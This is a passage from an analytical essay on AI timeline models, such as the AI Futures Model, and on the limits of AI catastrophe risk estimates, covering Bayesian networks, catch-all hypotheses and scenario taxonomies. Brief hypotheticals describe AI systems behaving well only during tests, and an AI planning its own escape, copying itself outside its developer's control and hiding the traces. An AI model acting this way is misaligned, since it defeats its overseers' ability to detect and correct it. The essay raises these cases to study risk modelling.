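Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's way of setting the target and added a feedback loop. AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, which speeds up progress in chips and software, and the resulting better systems then take over more tasks. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Most of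 that change came from the updated inputs rather than the equations. *GATE* (2025), a later model in the same family, adds investors who buy more compute as AI becomes more useful. Its median settings give 2034.

Some older and cruder forecasts look better than Cotra's so far. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers' operations per second with the brain's and arrived at the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec used much the same method in 1988 and predicted 2010, so it is hard to say how much credit the method deserves.

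### The AI Futures Model, step by step

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Their group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model behind the scenario in December 2025 and revised the replacement in August 2026. The current model gives dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and a Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. The next milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

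The model's measure of ability is effective compute:

E = C × S,

where C is training compute and S is software efficiency. If new algorithms reach the same ability with half the compute, S doubles.

As E grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model adds up human and AI work on each task i to get Gᵢ, and combines the tasks into total coding labour:

L = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2.

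Because the exponent is negative, the slowest tasks limit L. Suppose coding consists of two equally important tasks, and AI makes one a hundred times faster. If nobody moves to the other task, L rises by only 41%.

Coding labour then combines with the compute available for experiments:

X = (α × K^σ + (1 − α) × M^σ)^(1/σ), with σ = −0.155.

X is the rate at which a company runs experiments, K is its experiment compute, and M is its coding labour. The model first shrinks K and M to allow for diminishing returns. Because σ is negative, even unlimited coding labour raises X only to a ceiling set by the compute. The forecasters are very unsure where that ceiling is, and their 90% range for the resulting speed-up in research runs from 2x to about 200x.

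Getting through more experiments helps less if they are the wrong ones. The model therefore multiplies X by T, which stands for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. By default the best human researchers get about four times as much from an experiment as the median researcher, and AI climbs through the human range and past it as E grows. Research effort is R = T × X, and it improves software at the rate

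dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R.

When β is larger, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster. The new value of S goes back into the first equation, and the loop starts again.

Most of the numbers in these equations are guesses, by the forecasters' own account. They run simulations with many different settings to get a spread of dates. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead explain the August changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One change is that the equations now require a company to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The three had not accounted for this before, and they say they may have missed similar things.

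They also changed how the model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive. The first version relied on time horizons, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The August version relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. A simplified form has only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

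But nobody knows today's uplift very well. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. The same calculation gives 13 months starting from 4 and 44 months starting from 1.04.

### The returns to research

Once AI does all the research, the forecast depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a single number, r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of total research effort yields r doublings of software capability, so even with a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

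If the amount of AI research grows in proportion to AI capability, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how sharp the threshold is by adding up the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, when the first takes three months.

| Returns r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 4,500 years |
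| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time by almost three-quarters. The first and last rows use the limits of the range for r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, which gives a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. Real progress would not follow the table to its extremes, because companies would keep adding chips in the slow cases and software would approach some limit in the fast ones. Still, plausible values of r give times ranging from months to millennia, so r alone can't support a confident forecast.

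The AI Futures Model has an equivalent threshold. If each doubling of effective compute yields m doublings of research taste, better taste is enough to accelerate progress when m is greater than β, and the ratio m/β takes the place of r. In the group's earlier AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of 2. With the newer model's median settings of December 2025, each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8, although 38% of the simulations still accelerated.

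In August 2026, after seeing early results from a test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimates of the rate at which AI gains taste, from 2.1 to 2.3, and of a top researcher's advantage over a median one, from 3.7 to 4. With everything else unchanged, that takes r from about 0.8 to 0.9. Kokotajlo's rate of 3 would take it to about 1.2. The two colleagues use the same equations, but their moderate disagreement about a quantity that researchers have barely begun to measure puts them on opposite sides of the threshold.

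Other models have the same difficulty. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates AI's progress in doing more kinds of research task (capability) from its progress in doing the same tasks with less compute (efficiency). He shows that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to be fast enough. Capability progress probably is, but efficiency progress is "on the knife-edge". Acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether it occurs.

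The result can also depend on what a modeller counts as research. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts and applies the results to two models. One of these models estimated the boost to research at about 0.09 for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. This was too little for acceleration, but the estimate did not include research taste, which was left for later work. The new measurements suggest that taste could add as much as 0.15 per point if AI directed all the experiments, which is potentially more than the factor the model included. *TasteVal* presents these calculations as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

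However, past progress may overstate what a company could do without adding chips, because some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that this effect is small because of how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

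### When the choice of curve decides the date

In 2025 titotal examined the equations and code of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One version of that model extended the trend in time horizons along a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of how capable AI is today, and that there was too little past data to justify choosing it over other curves.

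Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and has to reach 1,024-hour tasks, which takes ten doublings. If every doubling takes five months, AI reaches the target in 50 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches the target in 33 months, and any other target, however distant, within 50. Starting from one-minute tasks instead adds about 30 months on the exponential curve, but only eight on the accelerating curve. On the accelerating curve, the forecast therefore depends more on the assumed 10% than on the measured ability of present systems.

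The forecasters defend the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, its time horizon will then be infinite, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. That is a fair reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't establish when, or by how much per doubling. The choice of curve also changes the forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the old model, with median settings, gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. In the new model, switching Kokotajlo's settings to an exponential curve delayed the Automated Coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034.

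By August 2026 the group had come to largely agree with the complaint. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists the disagreement over the curve as one of the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. This was one reason the group preferred coding uplift, whose results depend less on the curve.

Another way to check a forecast is to build a much simpler model and see whether it gives a similar answer. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight, which gave a median of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research. That was not far from the larger model's results at the time. But two models that share assumptions about the growth of compute and algorithms will make the same mistake if those assumptions are wrong. By the end of the year, the dates in both forecasts looked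 too late.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table below includes FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
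|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro score by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours long | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
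| *AI 2027*: largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most did, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

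He attributes his errors to a few causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one. He also misread test scores, which follow a kind of curve where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Finally, he had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to find something new.

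The faster trend explains most of the six misses in the table, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Forecasters who have so far been right about the wider economy mostly predicted little change in growth and employment. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience on a shorter timescale. In January 2026 she predicted that by December AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. The best system at the time managed about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that weeks later a new system reached about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast much too conservative. However, the confidence interval for the new system ran from 5 to 66 hours, so part of the problem is that the measurements have become very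 rough.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was 2031. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier after faster progress in coding, and by August Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. In a later study, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

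Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All the forecasters in the group now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

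That is a large change to rest mainly on one study, and the study has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.4, the model's August forecast would look much less mistaken.

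Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the study that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he is less sure that progress will then accelerate. More capable AI has clearly produced much more research labour. The pace of progress also doubled without a matching jump in chips, which is evidence against the view that labour is useless without more compute. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and he thinks acceleration "could go either way".

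There is also evidence that the models overstate what AI can do outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The time horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long for both companies, and those that other forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. So forecasters can underestimate test scores while overestimating practical ability, and this gap will distort the dates predicted by a model anchored to benchmarks.

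### Inputs, equations and missing causes

Cotra's large error was to set one input, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, too low. Davidson's inputs and the trend Todd chose were also too low. If all errors were like these, models would improve steadily as data came in.

With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the *AI 2027* model to December 2031 in its replacement. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to changed inputs, including slower growth in compute and staff. It attributes another two to changes in the equations for partly automated research. The old model implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder, which its makers had not realised, and it also contained a bug. The remaining year came from adding compute for experiments, which the old model had left out.

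The corrections look sound, but within a year the same group expected an even more capable system in 2027. Nobody knows the true date yet, but if the forecasters' present view is right, fixing real faults in the model made its forecast less accurate. Some of the old errors had probably been offsetting others. Lifland had also pushed his date back from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. That kind of allowance had improved his forecast with the previous model, but this time it seems to have moved his date in the wrong direction.

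Lifland and colleagues list several possible reasons for the miss in November but reach no firm conclusion. For now, they keep the equations and discard the simulations that don't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations give a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring them to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the median later. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right and its settings are wrong. If the structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may fit the recent data by accident, and their agreement is weak evidence about the future.

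New methods are harder to account for than either. Kokotajlo thinks much of the speed-up since 2024 may have come from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Davidson counts this expansion as a gain that did not depend on more research effort. A modeller can include such a gain as a faster trend once it has happened, but a trend fitted to earlier years would not have predicted it.

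### What the dates leave out

Even a perfect model of this kind would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Since August the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so they apply only if nobody slows it down. The model has no variable for whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended, whether somebody uses them in an attack, or whether governments fight over them. Users can represent policy only by reducing the compute available to developers, which is how the project estimates the effect of delaying training. Halstead suspects that companies may be unable to hand all their coding to AI until they can trust it more, but the equations don't represent that constraint separately either.

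*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes safety research. It starts from the project's estimate that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to dominance over top experts, and lets a company divide its compute between serving customers, building better models and making those models safe. The result depends on how much each unit of compute improves safety, which is uncertain.

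*AI 2027* also made forecasts about society, which have fared worse than its technical ones. In August its makers judged that technical and commercial progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by the middle of 2026, which had not happened by then, and its biggest numerical miss was on how much the public would care about AI.

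A model of AI progress supplies the weights on slow and rapid progress in the law of total probability, but the probability of catastrophe in each case has to come from another source. The expert panel's figures for 2050 are 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If these are the only two cases, raising the weight on rapid progress from 25% to 75% raises the total from 2% to 4%. Even certainty of rapid progress would give only 5%, so anyone who believes the risk is 50% must have reasons that don't come from a model of AI progress.

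## Why a list of possible futures cannot be both complete and detailed

The expert panel's two cases, slow and rapid progress, leave out most of what people disagree about. Carlsmith and Soares differ over how governments would react to a disaster, and rapid progress is presumably less dangerous if governments react well. An analyst can split each case in two to reflect this, and might then split again on whether alignment turns out to be hard, and again on whether one company is far ahead of the others. Each split makes the list more informative but doubles its length.

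### What each extra question costs

Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers. An analyst who spent one minute on each combination would need about two years, working nonstop. A full joint distribution gives every combination its own probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the others, and the analyst has 1,048,575 numbers to estimate. If each question had three possible answers, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations.

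Carlsmith avoided this by calculating the probability of only one of the 64 combinations of his six premises, the one in which all six are true. He needed only six numbers for this, but their product is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could also happen in the combinations he left out.

An analyst can limit the number of estimates by recording only each question's own probability and how strongly each pair of answers is related. For n questions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Twenty have 190, which is still manageable, but pairs can miss connections among three or more answers. Suppose two governments each have an even chance of restricting AI, independently of each other, and AI companies move abroad if exactly one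 of them does and stay otherwise. Knowing what one government did leaves the chance of a move at 50%, so every pair of answers looks unrelated, even though knowing what both governments did is enough to tell whether the companies move.

### What a Bayesian network saves

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For each variable, the analyst gives a probability for every combination of its direct causes, called its parents. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete combination:

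P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of a project that turns arguments about AI risk into such networks, uses a lawn as an example. Rain affects whether somebody turns on the sprinkler, and both affect whether the grass is wet. The grass is wet 99% of the time after rain and sprinkling, 80% after rain alone, 90% after sprinkling alone and 1% after neither. The network needs seven numbers: one for rain, two for the sprinkler and four for the grass. The full joint distribution also needs seven, because every possible arrow is present. The network needs fewer numbers when an arrow is missing. For example, if we add whether a path is slippery, and this depends only on whether the grass is wet, the network needs two more numbers, while the full joint distribution needs eight more.

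The last column below assumes that no variable has more than three parents.

| Yes-or-no questions | Numbers in the full joint distribution | Pairs | Most numbers a network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 10 | 23 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 45 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 190 | 143 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 435 | 223 |

When we leave out an arrow, we assume that one thing makes no difference to another once we know the other's parents. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk go further and treat all their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has five steps and there is a 30% chance that a given system can do each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If a system that has managed the earlier steps has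 an 80% chance of managing the next, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or 12.3%. That is about fifty times as high, even though the overall chance for each step is still 30%.

An analyst can put the missing arrows back, but every arrow requires more numbers, and there may be no evidence for them. Jackson and colleagues warn that the added numbers can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a network can't directly represent AI that speeds up AI research. The usual solution is to copy every variable for each period. Twenty yes-or-no questions repeated for each of five years make 100 variables, with about 10³⁰ combinations.

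### Discoveries that nobody can describe yet

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows which questions to ask, but some of the most important questions may concern inventions that nobody has thought of. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that we cannot predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, and we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that there can be no historical science that corresponds to theoretical physics.

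Popper supports the second premise by arguing that predicting a piece of knowledge means already having it, as McDonough explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's “Historicism”*. For example, someone who could describe in working detail the training method that researchers will invent in 2035 would already have invented it.

Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but many forecasts don't need that content. The AI researchers who expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 were wrong by decades. But they didn't need to know the solution to name a date, and Popper's argument doesn't rule out someone else naming a more accurate one. Likewise, Cotra could have assumed that algorithms would improve faster without inventing any herself.

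Popper himself limited his conclusion. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his remark that the argument does not refute every kind of social prediction. He allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and the conditional probabilities in a risk model take this form. An essay in Mises Wire also objects that his argument does not rule out all knowledge of the future. Discoveries may strongly influence history and still leave parts of it predictable.

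For AI risk, though, the effects of a discovery often depend on its content. A new training method might make AI systems easier or harder to control, depending on how it works. A forecaster can count the major methods of the past fifteen years and estimate how often another will appear, but has much less evidence for estimating how much the next one will raise or lower the danger. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a list that names every important discovery. An analyst could still include a case such as "a discovery makes AI systems much easier to control" and look for evidence about how likely it is.

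### None of the above

Statisticians ran into the same difficulty when they tried to assign probabilities to scientific hypotheses. *G.A. Barnard: The “catch-all” factor* (2017) reprints a 1962 exchange in which George Barnard reminded Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to one "only if all possibilities are taken into account". Barnard didn't think anybody could list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage answered that one can always complete the list with "something else", though he admitted that any probability calculated on that assumption would be vague.

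In a list of theories, philosophers call "something else" the catch-all hypothesis. It corresponds to the residual in a list of scenarios. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows what can happen without one. In its example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive. If she initially thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence) now makes the careless one 3.2 million times as likely as the careful one.

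Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated and turn positive whatever she tests. Even if she had given this only a 1% chance at the start, its probability after five positive tests would be 98%. Her earlier calculation was correct, but it gave near-certainty only because her list of explanations was so short. She did have a clue that the list was incomplete, since even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes out of five only once in about 3,000 visits. An analyst of AI catastrophe can't count on a similar clue, because the surprising result might be the catastrophe itself.

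The inspector can't calculate how likely five positive tests would be if the catch-all were true, because, as Wenmackers and Romeijn stress, it has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses". The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed not giving it a number. John Earman considered giving it a reserve of probability, from which each new theory takes a share when someone thinks of it, but he disliked that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares merely because they came later. If the reserve starts at 40% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 20% and the fourth 2.5%.

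Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. When a new hypothesis appears, they split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all, and keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses the same. In a list of AI scenarios, adding a newly imagined disaster would therefore not change the relative odds of the old ones. That is often reasonable, but an analyst who first realises that AI systems might recognise tests and behave well during them should also become less confident in every listed scenario in which testing catches the fault.

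Ignoring the catch-all can be unsafe even if its probability is very low. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, argue this about very implausible theories. Leaving them out hardly changes the probability that the favoured theory is false, but it can greatly change how likely the evidence would be if that theory were false. Similarly, leaving out improbable futures can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare outcome. Suppose the listed futures have a combined probability of 99% and a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, while the unlisted 1% has a 50% risk. The total risk is about 0.6%, and about five-sixths of it comes from the unlisted futures.

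Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that such gaps have been normal in fundamental science. He calls the missing theories unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for example, assumed that parents' bodies produce the material that passes traits to their offspring. He did not consider that parents and offspring might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, which would also have fitted his evidence. Stanford concludes that when scientists accept a theory because they have ruled out all the rivals they can think of, they are probably overlooking others.

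People reason in the same way when they call an AI catastrophe unlikely because every listed route to it seems blocked, or likely because every listed defence seems to fail. Stanford's argument doesn't show which of these conclusions is more wrong. It is also about fundamental theories. Practical risk models are a separate matter, and there are measurements of how much they have left out.

### Knowing that something is missing

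In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a 2021 book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a list can fall short. They imagine a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a home and has considered two cases, one where her rent rises and one where it stays the same or falls. If she realises that the landlord might sell the flat, she has to add a case because her list was incomplete. They call this expansion. If she realises that interest rates matter too, she has to split her existing cases because they were too coarse for her decision. They call this refinement.

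Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can reason about a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. To define it, a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities so that she could subtract the known ones. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the person suspects she has left out. People often have grounds for this suspicion because they have learned that surprises are common in new or very complicated situations. Their example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour this under every outcome she can list and still reject it because she expects side effects that she can't list.

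Considerations left off the list can also count in favour of a choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who decided on it did not consider climate change, though scientists had already described the greenhouse effect. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the choice of hydropower over coal now looks right, partly because of climate change.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws a much more sceptical conclusion. He asks whether we can tell if an action makes the long-run future better overall, counting everyone it will ever affect. He argues that our list of considerations is a biased sample, because we notice possibilities that interest us, that our friends discuss or that make action look worthwhile, and that we don't know which way the bias runs overall. He therefore assigns ranges instead of single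 numbers, and calls one action better than another only if it is better under every reasonable choice within those ranges.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. He guesses that working on it could lower by up to 2 percentage points, or raise by up to 1, the probability that AI systems disempower humanity, permanently impose their own values and start colonising space. The work might prevent a disaster, but it might also make AI companies complacent. He says he made the numbers up, and that his point is that he has no reason to prefer narrower ranges. Since the ranges allow the work to do net good or net harm, he suspends judgement.

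*Unawareness as a computational constraint* replies that being unaware of a possibility results from limited computation. On this view, ordinary probabilities can represent the remaining uncertainty, even if it is vast. This seems right for the million combinations of answers to twenty known questions, which we could examine with more computing time. It is less convincing for questions that depend on concepts nobody has yet. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, written as a dialogue, objects that hypothetical cases make the most radical readings of DiGiovanni's claim implausible, and that he doesn't specify whose understanding he says is too coarse.

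DiGiovanni's conclusion does not carry over directly to the probability of a catastrophe by 2050. He needs to know how good or bad each future would be over an enormous stretch of time, while a risk estimate requires only the chance of one defined event within a few decades. But the part of his reasoning about the most obvious reply to complaints of incomplete lists applies to both.

### Lists that are complete by definition

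A list of possible futures is easy to make complete. Either an AI catastrophe happens by 2050 or it doesn't, and no future discovery can add a third case. The analyst can also make more detailed lists that are still complete, for example by dividing futures according to whether the largest training run of 2030 uses more than some amount of computing power, or whether the United States has a licensing law by then. Every possible future has a place on such a list, including those that nobody has imagined. An incomplete list of scenarios therefore does not by itself show that a deductive estimate is impossible.

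The hard part is justifying the probabilities. A die can come to rest in countless positions, but we can sort them by which face is up and give each face one-sixth because the die is symmetrical. A motor insurer can rely on accident records instead. For AI catastrophe by 2050, we have neither symmetry nor records. To defend a number, an analyst has to consider what could happen within each category, and some of those possibilities will again be unlisted. DiGiovanni makes this point in reply to the proposal to use exhaustive categories, saying that each category would need its own catch-all.

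By the law of total probability, the risk in a coarse case is a weighted average of the risks in the detailed cases inside it. The panel's 5% for 2050 under rapid progress, for example, would be correct if developers were reckless in a quarter of those futures, with a 17% risk, and careful in the rest, with a 1% risk. If they were reckless in half, the figure should be 9%, even though the list of coarse cases would be unchanged and still complete. A forecaster who gives 5% therefore implicitly assumes something about how developers behave, even without considering it.

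More detail helps only if there is evidence for the extra numbers. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that present data justify very detailed models, which can seem more accurate than they are and depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Splitting a case in two is worthwhile when the risk differs a lot between the two parts and the analyst knows something about each. Splitting slow from rapid progress meets both conditions fairly well, since there are models and past data for the speed of progress. Splitting by the temperament of whoever runs the leading AI company in 2035 might matter just as much, but the analyst would have to make several guesses instead of one.

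### Ways of shortening the list

Morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, begins with a table in which each column lists the possible values of one uncertainty. Five uncertainties with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The analyst compares the values two at a time, which takes 160 judgements, instead of reading every combination, and strikes out pairs that can't occur together. For example, "one company is years ahead of all the others" contradicts "ten companies have equally capable systems". Removing that pair removes 64 combinations, and removing a few dozen pairs can leave a list short enough to read.

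The method can't add a column that nobody thought of. It can also keep combinations whose values are consistent in pairs but not all together. The more serious danger is that analysts will remove pairs that are unlikely rather than impossible. If catastrophe is much more probable in strange futures than in ordinary ones, removing these pairs may leave most of the risk out of the table. The method also doesn't assign probabilities to the combinations that remain.

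A hazard taxonomy replaces the list of futures with a list of places to look for dangers. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that sorts an AI system's features into capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (roughly, what the system is in a position to do) and the areas of life in which it could cause harm. The analyst asks, for each category, how a system could do damage by being competent or incompetent, and traces paths forward from the features and backward from the harms. This can reveal dangers nobody has written a scenario for. But people build the categories from what they already know about AI, so a new kind of danger may fit none of them or fall between two.

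Taxonomies can also list the same danger twice. According to Jackson and colleagues, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible and observed risks, has many overlapping entries. If "cyberattacks using AI" and "failures of the power grid caused by AI" each have a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one is between 2% and 4%, depending on how much they overlap. Computer security analysts can share a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, but no equivalent exists yet for loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, or chemical and biological weapons.

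Even a good taxonomy may have more entries than anyone can model. A method by Murray and colleagues, which Jackson's paper also covers, sorts attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and how, and then models a representative few. With six kinds of attacker, five kinds of target and four methods, there would be 120 types. Modelling ten well-chosen scenarios might show which step in an attack is easiest to block, but simply adding up their probabilities would leave out the risk from the types nobody modelled. Jackson and colleagues know of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

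Analysts can also group scenarios by their effects. Nuclear safety analysts sort thousands of possible accident sequences by the condition each leaves the reactor in, because the release of radiation depends mainly on that condition. An analyst of AI risk could group all scenarios in which a system copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, whether the cause was theft, a bug or the system's own plan, and estimate the damage once for the whole group.

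Grouping scenarios by their effect works if the cause no longer matters once the effect has occurred. For an escaped AI system, the cause may matter a great deal. If thieves copied the system and the developer noticed within an hour, people would be looking for it, but nobody would be if the system had planned its own escape and hidden the traces. The analyst can split the group by whether anyone has noticed the escape, then perhaps by whether the system can improve itself, and so on, until there are almost as many groups as there were scenarios. The analyst also still has to estimate how often such escapes will happen. Without a record of past escapes, that means estimating from the causes, including any that nobody has thought of.

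## What earlier risk models and forecasts left out

Engineers had to work with incomplete lists of possible accidents long before anyone tried to calculate the risk from AI. Some of their models are now old enough to compare with what happened, which gives a rough idea of how much they left out.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full model of how a nuclear power plant might melt down. The study combined event trees, which started from faults such as a broken pipe, with fault trees for the safety systems. Out of an enormous number of possible accident sequences, a team led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and government official Saul Levine picked a fairly small number that seemed to matter and added up their probabilities. The total was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year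 is one reactor running for a year).

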